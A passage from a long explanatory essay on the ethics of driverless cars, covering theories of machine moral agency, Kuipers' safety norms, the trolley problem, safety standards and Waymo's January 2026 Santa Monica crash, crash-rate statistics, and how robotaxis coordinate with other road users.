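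Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further than Moor and left the mind out of the definition entirely. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, begin from the idea that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which one describes it, meaning the set of features one chooses to observe. Floridi, in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, gives the example of a traffic light. For most purposes it is enough to record whether the light is red, amber or green, but someone who wants to build one needs to specify wavelengths. At a chosen level, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

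- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An agent is a moral agent if it can do good or evil. Whether a driverless car qualifies depends on who is looking:

| Criterion | What a pedestrian can observe | What an engineer can observe |
|---|---|---|
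| **Interactivity** | The car slows when she steps off the kerb. | Sensor readings change the planned path. |
| **Autonomy** | The car pulls away with nobody near it. | A message from the company started the trip. |
| **Adaptability** | The car leaves people more room than it did last month. | The company installed new software. |

The car easily meets all three criteria at the pedestrian's level, but at the engineer's level the first is the only one it clearly meets. Its adaptability there depends on whether the software can rewrite its own rules while the car is in service or only the company can change them. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses this difference against Floridi and Sanders, arguing that a machine that can't modify the table controlling it is not a moral agent from the designer's point of view, and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

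Floridi and Sanders accept that agency is relative to a level of abstraction, so they could say that both descriptions are correct. But some levels suit a purpose better than others. The pedestrian's level is the right one for deciding whether to step out, because she has no other information. After a collision, investigators can read the company's records, so they would have no good reason to judge the car as if they had only the pedestrian's information.

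The two philosophers also separate accountability from responsibility. They call an agent accountable for a good or bad result if it is the source of that result, and responsible only if it also had the right intentions. So a car that injures a cyclist can be accountable without intending any harm. Véliz replies that a moral agent is by definition something we can evaluate as responsible, so an accountable machine that nobody can blame is not a moral agent. The dispute is partly about words, since everyone involved agrees that the car can cause harm and that it makes no sense to resent it.

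The more damaging objection is that the definition is far too broad. An email filter shows this better than Véliz's example of a tornado, which acts without human help but doesn't obviously change its own rules, so the criterion of adaptability may exclude it. The filter sorts each message on arrival, empties its quarantine folder overnight, and revises its sorting rules whenever the user corrects a mistake. If it hides a letter from a hospital, it has done harm, and the definition makes it a moral agent accountable for that harm. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge the wider class of moral agents as a drawback of their approach, but they are content for it to include animals and organisations.

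Their account of good and evil is also very strict. They define a threshold for acceptable conduct and call an agent good if all its actions meet it and evil if any action violates it. Under this definition, a car that has blocked a crosswalk once would be evil, and so would almost every human driver.

An email filter can meet the three criteria because none of them requires a system to be sensitive to moral considerations. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen treat ethical sensitivity as a separate dimension from autonomy, and Misselhorn gives the example of an aircraft's autopilot, which has plenty of autonomy but little or no ethical sensitivity. A driverless car that takes account of a pedestrian's fear has some of both. That is a good reason to distinguish the car from the filter, which Floridi and Sanders's definition can't do.

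### Free will without moral responsibility

Johnson claims that machines lack freedom. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that this can't be settled by pointing out that a computer does what its program and inputs make it do. People are made of cells, which are also mindless, so if having mindless parts ruled out free will, people wouldn't have it either. He proposes three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for free will. The system must act towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternatives to choose from. And its beliefs, desires or intentions must make the difference to how it acts.

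The second condition seems to exclude any deterministic program. List answers that what a system can do depends on how finely we describe it. Given the exact state of every circuit, a car at a junction may be able to do only one thing. But if we say only that it wants to reach the station and has noticed a cyclist, it can either wait or go. He thinks this coarser description is the one that matters for choice, in people as well as in machines. We also need it after an accident, when we ask why a car failed to stop at the junction.

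The third condition has two tests. Suppose a car's software registers that a pedestrian is about to cross, and the car stops. That internal state made the difference if the car wouldn't have stopped without it and would also stop with it in similar circumstances. If a faulty brake stopped the car, the car would have stopped anyway, so the internal state fails the first test.

List has a way to avoid counting too many systems as agents, which is a problem for Floridi and Sanders's definition. He would credit a system with free will only if describing it as making choices explains what it does clearly better than describing it as a mechanism. A thermostat fails this test because the mechanical explanation is simpler and just as good, and an ordinary chess computer fails too. A driverless car might pass if its software were so complex that nobody could explain its driving in any other way. Strangely,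 the car might then seem to lose its free will when engineers got better at reading its software. List can reply that a good explanation is evidence of free will rather than its definition, so the engineers would have discovered that the car never had free will. But then nobody should be very confident about whether the cars we have now have it.

He also considers the objection that a driverless car does nothing until somebody gives it a destination. He answers that the car may still make choices during the trip, and compares an idle car to a hibernating animal.

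Even if all this is right, it doesn't make the car blameworthy. List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires moral cognition. He thinks great apes probably have free will but largely lack moral cognition, and a driverless car might be in the same position. People who think free will requires more than List's three conditions will object that he is describing something else. But his version matches the distinction judges draw between a planned crime and harm done by a sleepwalker, and it weakens Johnson's argument. A car's lack of moral understanding is a better reason to deny that it is a moral agent than its lack of freedom.

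### Which practices should include machines?

In 2020, Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe, philosophers at the University of Gothenburg, proposed giving up the search for the conditions of moral agency. They thought the dispute between the standard and functional views was confused and had little practical use. They proposed asking instead how far machines should take part in human practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents.

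Those practices include testing drivers before letting them on the road, expecting them to explain themselves after a crash, fining them, suspending their licences, resenting them and sometimes forgiving them. A driverless car can take a driving test, and an authority can suspend it from the road. It may be able to provide a record that explains what it did. Fining it makes no sense unless it has money, and forgiving it would be odd. A city can therefore set a driving test for the car without first deciding whether it is a moral agent.

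Véliz is unsatisfied with Behdadi and Munthe's suggestion that we stop asking whether machines are truly moral agents. She says people ask because the answer has practical consequences. If machines aren't moral agents, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do, and if they are, we should presumably sue them, jail them and grant them rights. But this supports Behdadi and Munthe's suggestion, since we could discuss those consequences directly. Their real disagreement with Véliz is over whether these practices have to be adopted together. The driving test suggests that they don't, because a car can take it without acquiring any rights.

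To decide whether a practice should include machines, we often still have to know whether they have the capacity on which it depends. For example, Véliz calls locking up a robot a mere show because, as Schmitz and Bryson also argued, machines don't mind penalties as people do. Behdadi and Munthe's approach divides the question of moral agency into smaller ones, some of which are much easier to answer.

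Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that any capacity could be enough. The paper is about language models, but its argument could apply to robots as well. It concerns normative standing, the position of someone whose statements and actions count as commitments. To have it, someone must belong to a practice in which others can challenge what they do, impose sanctions, and withdraw their entitlements, and they must bear the consequences. Fenoglio argues that no test of an isolated system could reveal this standing, however capable the system was, because standing is a position in relation to others. Similarly, a test of a woman's knowledge of the law could not show whether she is a judge.

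This is almost the reverse of Semler's view that a robot with the right capacities would be a moral agent whether or not anyone treated it as one. Fenoglio thinks a machine could explain its conduct perfectly and still commit itself to nothing. At present, a driverless car lacks the standing he describes. A city can withdraw the car's permission to drive, but the company loses the revenue and has to answer the complaint. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a position of their own. If they could, he would need to explain what it means for a machine to bear a consequence, and Himma's question about pride and shame would then be hard to avoid.

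### Can a robot owe anyone anything?

Kuipers doesn't require robots to be moral agents in the full sense, so he doesn't need to settle whether they can be. He leaves open whether they will ever care about losing life, freedom or opportunities, and relies on the people behind a robot to care if it loses its place in society.

That is enough as long as misconduct has consequences for those people. A company that could lose its permit over blocked crosswalks will stop its cars from blocking them. It has less reason to fix a car that hurries old people slightly, since few of them will report it, and a company that is about to close may have no reason at all. Kuipers's arrangement puts the company in the position of Kant's merchant, who is honest because honesty is profitable. The merchant's customers still get fair prices, and pedestrians likewise mostly need the car to stop, whatever the company's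 motive.

Unlike the merchant, the car has no interests for honesty to serve. Rawls required the members of a society to recognise its rules as binding, and it is doubtful that something which can't do so has any obligations. An obligation seems to require the capacity to recognise a rule, even if one hasn't used it. A parking rule binds a foreign visitor who has never heard of it but could learn it and see why it applies to him. A sleepwalker who wanders into the road has broken no obligation, because he can't respond to any rule until he wakes. Semler similarly concludes that a machine that could take moral requirements as reasons for acting would be subject to them, whether or not it felt anything.

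By that standard, today's driverless cars have no obligations, but they can still follow rules. A car may stop at a crosswalk because its software contains a rule about crosswalks, and without that rule it would have driven on. A river, by contrast, stays within its banks without following a rule. One can say that the car follows the rule, and that it does wrong by the standard of the road when it fails to, without saying that it owes the pedestrian anything.

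Somebody does owe her something. A company can have obligations without being conscious, though Semler notes that a company, unlike a robot, at least contains conscious people. Nyholm, whom List quotes, thinks we should see such a machine's actions as part of a collaboration in which humans start, supervise and manage it. The obligation to stop at the crosswalk then belongs to the people in the collaboration, who can recognise it and use the car to meet it. This works only while the collaboration includes people. If a delivery company went bankrupt and one of its robots kept rolling along the sidewalk on its last instructions, there might be nobody left who could meet the obligation, but the people in the robot's way would need it to stop as much as before.

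## How careful must a robot be not to hurt anyone?

The people behind a driverless car need to know what their obligations require of the car before they can use it to meet them. The most basic obligation is not to hurt anybody. In *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, Kuipers tried to turn this into norms that a machine could follow and that people on the street could rely on. He began with a rule modelled on Asimov's first law, that a robot will never harm a human being, and labelled it SN-0 (SN for "social norm").

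No car could keep SN-0. Kuipers calls it impossibly sweeping even without Asimov's further demand that a robot prevent harm from other causes. One reason is that a moving car needs some distance to stop, and a person can always step out closer than that. Suppose a car going 25 mph starts braking 0.2 seconds after a pedestrian appears and slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. It still travels about 11 metres before it stops, so it will hit anyone who steps out five metres ahead. A pedestrian can't count on a norm that every car will break sooner or later.

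Kuipers therefore distinguished deliberate from accidental harm and arrived at three norms:

- **SN-1:** A robot never harms a human being deliberately.
- **SN-2:** In any given situation, a robot is at most as likely to hurt someone by accident as a skilled and alert human would be.
- **SN-3:** A robot must learn to anticipate and avoid "Deadly Dilemmas", which are emergencies where all it can do is choose whom to kill.

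SN-1 forbids only deliberate harm. Every car that drives past a school puts children at some risk, and its makers know that. This doesn't break SN-1, because neither the makers nor the software has chosen to hit a child. The car would break it by steering at one person to save another. Engineers can check for this without settling whether a car has intentions. The software compares possible paths before it takes one, so they can test whether it would ever pick a path because it led into one person rather than another.

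SN-2 sets a level of competence, and Kuipers points out that people already hold each other to a similar standard. Young drivers face restrictions until they have enough experience, and old drivers are expected to cut down or stop as their abilities decline. He thinks a driverless car should likewise monitor whether it can drive safely, and stop and ask for help when it can't.

But the words "in any given situation" leave a gap. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars gets into 100 emergencies in a year and hits someone in 10 of them, while skilled human drivers covering the same distance get into only 20 emergencies and hit someone in 5. The cars satisfy SN-2 because they have a 10% chance of hitting someone in an emergency, compared with 25% for the human drivers. Yet they hurt twice as many people, so SN-3 is needed to close the gap.

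### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Philosophers use the problem to explore moral intuitions, and it is easy to adapt to driverless cars. Kuipers calls it a Deadly Dilemma when a car can't stop in time and has to hit one of two groups of people.

In 2018, Edmond Awad and his colleagues reported on the Moral Machine, an online survey of the public about such cases. As Kuipers describes it, participants saw a driverless car with several passengers speeding towards several pedestrians on a narrow street. The car could either kill all the pedestrians or crash into a barrier and kill all the passengers. Participants learned details such as the possible victims' number, age, gender, social class and species, and whether they were criminals, and then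 chose who should die. The researchers assumed that each participant was maximising expected utility, which let them infer from the choices how much people valued each characteristic and how this varied between parts of the world.

The survey may be a reasonable way to find out what people prefer when they have only two options, although Kuipers notes that its methods and significance are controversial. He doubts that it is any guide to designing a car. His main objection is that the scenario starts too late, when the car first senses the pedestrians and is already going too fast to stop. Earlier, the road narrowed and lost its shoulders, and a driver who noticed could have slowed enough to stop for whatever appeared. Kuipers calls this moment the upstream decision point. Learner drivers meet the same idea in a well-known test question about a ball that bounces into the road. The right answer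 is to slow down or stop, because a child may be running after it.

People often find upstream decision points by thinking back over what went wrong. Kuipers says this is futile and can lead to depression after a unique event, but is valuable when similar events are likely. A driver who has had a bad fright in a narrow street enters the next narrow street more slowly. Kuipers compares this to Aristotle's view that virtue is a skill that improves with experience, like carpentry. An expert driver acts early and so avoids emergencies that would look like dilemmas to a novice.

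He also doubts that a car could ever be sure it was in a true dilemma. Its sensors are imperfect, so its readings fit a whole range of situations. In some of these, somebody will die whatever the car does. In many others, a pedestrian jumps back or the brakes work slightly better than expected, and everyone lives. Kuipers puts it like this:

p(near miss | observation) ≫ p(deadly dilemma | observation)

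A near miss is far more likely than a true dilemma, given what the car has observed. He concludes that the car should immediately brake as hard as it can and steer to minimise the risk of injury.

Kuipers gives no measurements to support the inequality, but it is plausible, and an invented example shows why it matters. A car with one passenger is heading for three pedestrians. If it crashes into a barrier, the passenger will certainly die. If it brakes, all three pedestrians will die if this is a true dilemma, and nobody will die if it is a near miss. With a 1% chance of a true dilemma, braking leads to 0.03 expected deaths and the barrier to 1. The barrier is the better choice only if the chance of a true dilemma is more than one in three. A car that sacrificed its passenger whenever it seemed to face a dilemma would therefore usually kill someone unnecessarily. The argument gets weaker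 as sensors improve, though, because a car that could measure every gap precisely might sometimes be almost certain that it faced a true dilemma.

Some people object that a dilemma is still possible, however unlikely, and that designers should program the car to make the right choice if one happens. Kuipers replies that by then no option is good, and that the moral choice for a designer is to build a car that recognises the upstream decision point, where it can still avoid the dilemma. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because with enough cars on the road a dilemma will eventually happen, and the software will do something when it does.

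But Kuipers does have a rule for that moment, which is to brake and steer towards the least risk of injury. The rule doesn't depend on anyone's age, class or criminal record, most of which a car could hardly detect anyway. Pedestrians can also learn to expect it. He leaves open how to add up the risks. If swerving would endanger one cyclist badly and going straight would endanger two pedestrians slightly, somebody has to decide in advance how the software compares those risks.

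Similar comparisons come up far more often in ordinary driving. The more room a car leaves a cyclist when overtaking, the closer it gets to oncoming traffic, so its position shifts a small amount of risk between the cyclist and its own passengers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, proposes that driverless cars should aim to reduce risk for their occupants and for other road users, without a disproportionate increase for any one group. This doesn't provide a formula either.

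### Who is the skilled and alert human?

To apply SN-2, someone has to decide how well a skilled and alert human drives. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had also considered two other standards. One was to be as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, and the other was to be safer than the average driver. The average is a lower standard than careful and competent because it includes drunk and distracted drivers.

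The UK government proposes to define careful and competent driving by behaviour, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Britain has too few driverless cars to produce statistically significant results soon, and collision figures would come too late for officials deciding whether to allow a new vehicle on the road. British driving-test officials have adapted the framework that examiners use for human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark, which would compare automated lane-keeping systems with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

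One of the ten draft principles is that driverless cars should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively", which is close to SN-3. The British standard therefore covers how a car drives before an emergency as well as during one. But it is vague enough that two good examiners could disagree about how slowly a careful driver would pass a school. Members of the public who discussed the phrase in government workshops also found it somewhat ambiguous. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines, while industry respondents said nobody had defined a higher one. The consultation closed in September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expected the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

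Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It has built a much more exact software model of the alert human. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues call the model NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. The model driver is always attentive, though they admit no real driver is. Its response time varies with the situation instead of being fixed, and it then brakes or steers as an attentive person would.

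The researchers, who work for Waymo, tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, they replaced drivers who had to respond to somebody else's sudden mistake with Waymo's software. In the 16 cases that required urgent braking or steering, the software avoided 12 collisions and the model human avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model human, and did better in every case.

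Sixteen cases is not many, but an always-attentive driver is a demanding standard, and the software beat it. However, the model driver starts from the car's own approach to the emergency, including its speed. Scanlon and colleagues chose this deliberately to isolate "collision avoidance" (the emergency response) from "conflict avoidance", such as keeping a sufficient distance and allowing for blocked views. NIEON is therefore a good test of SN-2, which also compares a robot and a human in the same situation. But it can't test SN-3, because it doesn't assess whether a careful driver would have arrived at that speed.

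Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does without a model human. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed it in 2017 as a set of mathematical limits that keep a car out of situations where a collision is unavoidable. Its best-known formula gives the smallest safe distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

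Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* is the front car's speed and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula covers a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate *B*. The rear car meanwhile accelerates at a rate *α* until it responds, and then brakes at a gentler rate *b*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *α* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8. The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is roughly two seconds of driving. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 too, the distance falls to about 13 metres. The formula is exact, but somebody has to choose the numbers, and that choice determines how careful the car is. A car that leaves 40 metres is safer if the one in front stops suddenly, but other drivers will probably keep cutting into the gap.

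### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo didn't name the model, but NIEON seems most likely.

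Some simple physics shows how much depends on the situation being the same. Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* when someone appears at a distance *d*. It starts braking after *t* seconds and then slows at a constant rate *a*. Then:

impact speed² = v² − 2a(d − vt)

The car travels *vt* before it starts to brake, leaving *d* − *vt* for braking. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time.

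Waymo's statement doesn't give *a* or *t*, so take 7 metres per second squared and 0.2 seconds, as in the earlier example. In metres per second, 17 mph is 7.6 and 6 mph is 2.7:

2.7² = 7.6² − 2 × 7 × (d − 7.6 × 0.2)

This puts the girl about 5.1 metres away when she appeared. A human who braked equally hard would hit her at 14 mph by responding after 0.5 seconds. On these assumptions, the whole difference between 6 mph and 14 mph comes from responding 0.3 seconds sooner. The same formula gives the results at other speeds:

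| Speed when the girl appears | Car (responds in 0.2 s) | Attentive human (responds in 0.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| **25 mph** | Hits her at 21 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |
| **17 mph** | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| **15 mph** | Stops in time | Hits her at 10 mph |
| **10 mph** | Stops in time | Stops in time |

At 10 mph, the car would have stopped almost three metres short of her, and even the slower human about a metre and a half short. The result for the car doesn't depend much on the assumed values. If a stretch of braking slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph, the same stretch will stop it from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph, whatever *a* and *t* are.

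If Waymo's figures are right, the car easily passed SN-2, because at 17 mph it did much better than an attentive human would have. But it may have failed SN-3. Kuipers wrote that norm for dilemmas between two groups of people, but his reasoning about upstream decision points applies equally when only one person is in danger. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school while other children were arriving. Driving the next 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 mph would have taken nine seconds longer.

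The car was at least driving well below the 25 mph speed limit. A car that crawled past every stationary vehicle in a city would hold up traffic, and one respondent to the British government warned that overcautious driverless cars might provoke human drivers to drive more aggressively. This argument is good for most streets but weak beside a school at drop-off time.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, based its preliminary findings partly on video from the car and a school camera. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) matches Waymo's account that the car was doing 17 mph and braked, but it adds details relevant to SN-3. The crash happened in a school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a stretch with a 15 mph limit. If the girl appeared 5 metres ahead of the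 car, it had left the slower stretch only about 7 metres before that point. Waymo's statement didn't mention the school.

The accounts also differ about where she came from. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, wrote that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB wrote that she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Suburban fits Waymo's description of a tall SUV. But a queue of cars outside a school is a fairly clear sign that children may be getting out, which makes the earlier decision point easier to recognise. The NTSB gives no impact speed and makes no comparison with a human driver, so both figures depend on Waymo's own account.

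NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is mainly examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, which is very close to asking whether it met SN-3. Waymo has replied to the agency's questions, including how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy. The NTSB was still investigating in September 2026, and neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion since.

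In June, Waymo (2026) announced a model that might help answer NHTSA's question. The Reference Driver, or ReD, is meant to represent a careful and competent human. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind it. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would respond to a threat, whereas ReD also simulates how a driver revises her beliefs about what other people will do and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo says ReD can model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the emergency altogether. One could therefore start a simulation as the car left the school and see what speed the model driver chose. Waymo's announcement doesn't include a result for Santa Monica, but the company has released research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers could try it.

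### Crash rates

Unlike NIEON, a comparison of crashes per mile accounts for how often a car gets into emergencies as well as how well it gets out of them. A fleet that drove too fast past schools would have more crashes even if its brakes responded perfectly.

The newest figures cover more than 220 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in five cities up to March 2026. Quartz (2026), citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that the cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had on comparable roads over the same period, 93% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

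These comparisons use injuries and airbag deployments because nobody can count minor crashes consistently. Waymo publishes data on the collisions it reports to the federal government. Excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 43% of them. No reliable figure exists for how often human drivers have such minor collisions, presumably because they seldom report them. Counting every crash would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are.

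The results are consistent with earlier ones. Waymo's *New Study* (2025) announced a journal paper that compared the company's cars with human drivers across 11 types of crash. Over 56.7 million miles, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The insurance study is useful because insurers count claims differently, although Waymo supplied the data on its vehicles.

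The rarest crashes are still hard to assess. Electrek (2025) noted that some of the 2025 study's results for particular types of crash weren't statistically significant because there were so few such crashes. Deaths are rarer still, at very roughly one for every 80 million miles Americans drive, so average drivers would cause about three in 220 million miles. A fleet no safer than average drivers would have about a 6% chance of covering that distance without a death. Analysts cited by Quartz also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

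Another criticism is that these studies compare Waymo with ordinary human drivers, whereas SN-2 requires a comparison with skilled and alert ones. This may not matter much, because the gap is so large. With 94% fewer serious crashes, Waymo's cars have 6 for every 100 that human drivers have, so careful drivers would have to be about 17 times safer than average to match them. Measuring careful drivers directly would be better but is difficult. For instance, one can't just subtract the crashes of people who use their phones. Scanlon and colleagues cite research which found that drivers who weren't on the phone were more likely to be doing something else that distracted them.

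Generalising from one company is also risky. The UK government cites Waymo's results as evidence that current driverless cars do better than the average driver, but warns that the results may not apply to other companies or to British roads.

A good average also doesn't show that the cars are careful everywhere. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warned the government that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. Streets beside schools at drop-off time probably account for a tiny part of 220 million miles, so a fleet could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse than a careful parent on those streets. To find out, we would need to know how often the cars drive through school zones and how often they hit someone there. NHTSA asked Waymo for the first number for every car, but the answer is blank in the public copy.

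## What else does a driverless car owe the people around it?

Crash figures leave out most of what a driverless car can do wrong without hitting anyone. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. He points out that such figures don't count the times a car blocks an ambulance or a bike lane, or passes a stopped school bus.

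People on the road count on a driverless car for at least six things besides avoiding collisions. Cars have fallen short on each of them:

- **Obeying traffic law.** In September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn right in front of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025).
- **Signalling intentions.** Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?* (2024) describes a ride in San Francisco on which the car signalled a left turn and then didn't make it. The passenger shrugged this off because human drivers do it too. Someone waiting to cross the side street might have minded more.
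- **Taking turns.** Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers go in the order they arrive. Fortune (2025) reported that the cars nevertheless disrupted traffic when a large power cut put out San Francisco's lights that December.
- **Keeping clear of emergencies.** In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, Texas, and backed over a hose. It got stuck there when the hose filled with water, a fire official said in The Austin Chronicle.
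- **Following police directions.** In March 2026, police and firefighters in Austin spent several minutes waving at four or five Waymo cars that were holding up ambulances. The cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance, the staff who help its cars from a distance.
- **Stopping, getting help and telling the truth after a crash.** In October 2023, a car run by the company Cruise dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and Cruise left this out of its report to federal regulators.

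Traffic law covers much of this list, but it gives little help with the small signals by which people settle who goes first.

### How people settle who goes first

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, has long argued that driving is a social activity as well as a mechanical one. In *Designing Motion*, Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen (2022) closely studied video of traffic in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States to see how road users coordinated, both through formal rules and through what they communicated by moving. They identified five basic elements: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine these to make and accept offers, make requests, and show urgency or a preference. For example, a driver can slow early to offer a gap to a car waiting to turn, and the waiting driver accepts by pulling out.

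*Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) summarises earlier research which found that pedestrians and drivers use eye contact to show whether they mean to cross or give way, and that a vehicle's speed affects whether people cross. A driverless car has no driver to look at, so other people have to read more from its movement.

Brown then studied how driverless cars handle these exchanges, working with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes their study, *The Halting Problem*. Companies keep most of their driving data secret, so the researchers analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts testing the cars. The main problem they found was that the cars often couldn't tell when to give way and when to go.

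In one video, two adults and two children stand at the kerb of a residential street with no crosswalk. An approaching car slows and the adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the sidewalk. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and apologises for the car.

Slowing down for a family at the kerb is sensible, and so is driving on when they wave. But the car stopped, which the family reasonably took as an offer to let them cross, and then moved just as they accepted. Driving past at a steady speed would probably have been less dangerous, though less polite.

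The study is good evidence of how such misunderstandings happen, but it can't show how often they happen. Enthusiasts choose what to film and upload, and the researchers studied the videos closely rather than counting incidents in a representative sample. The software has also changed a great deal since 2023.

Brown has since filmed driverless cars in the United States himself, while Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University rode self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and filmed them from several angles. They look for moments when an interaction goes wrong and annotate what each party did. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the cars still have trouble at four-way stops. A car arrives, stops and waits a long time before pulling away. Sometimes it pulls away at the same moment as another car, so it stops again, and the other driver can't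 tell whether it is going.

Pelikan explains that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A person who stops in the middle of an exchange is still communicating, and others will act on what they think the stop means. She suggests that when people make room for a car, it should accept quickly.

Engineers haven't usually considered what a car's movements communicate to other road users. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, by researchers who worked with engineers at Nissan, notes that the engineers there didn't initially plan movements with this in mind. A car may pause for two seconds simply because its software needs that long to reach sufficient confidence, but a driver across the intersection will probably take the pause as an invitation to go.

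Stopping can also do harm when the car isn't negotiating with anybody. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes. Engineers call the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip a "minimal risk condition". Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams show why the industry's standard needs to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He is right to want a minimum, because a car that stops in a live lane mostly passes the risk to the people behind it.

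Replacing the human drivers wouldn't remove the need for customs either. InsideEVs' *‘Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!’* describes three Waymo cars on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. Two had touched, the third had come to a stop facing them, and none backed up.

### Making the cars more assertive

For years, Waymo's cars mostly let others go first when a situation was unclear. The company has since tried to make them "confidently assertive", Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager, told Bindley (2025) in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Ludwick said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

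Bindley also collected people's accounts of what they had seen on the streets. Two Waymo cars changed lanes together in a tunnel where the driver behind them had never seen anyone change lanes. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signalling. A third started to accelerate when a man on a crosswalk had only just cleared its front, and he guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming. A San Francisco resident passed on a friend's story of a car that rolled through a stop sign, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing.

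Not everyone minded. One regular passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She now finds that they drive at least as well as an Uber driver.

These stories are weak evidence of how much the cars changed. People remember surprising behaviour, and they have more chances to see it as a fleet grows. The cars didn't always yield to pedestrians before, either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how, a year before Bindley's article, a *Washington Post* columnist recorded more than a dozen Waymos that failed to yield to him at a crosswalk. According to 404 Media, NBC News interviewed 30 crossing guards at San Francisco schools, and one in four reported a close call with a Waymo.

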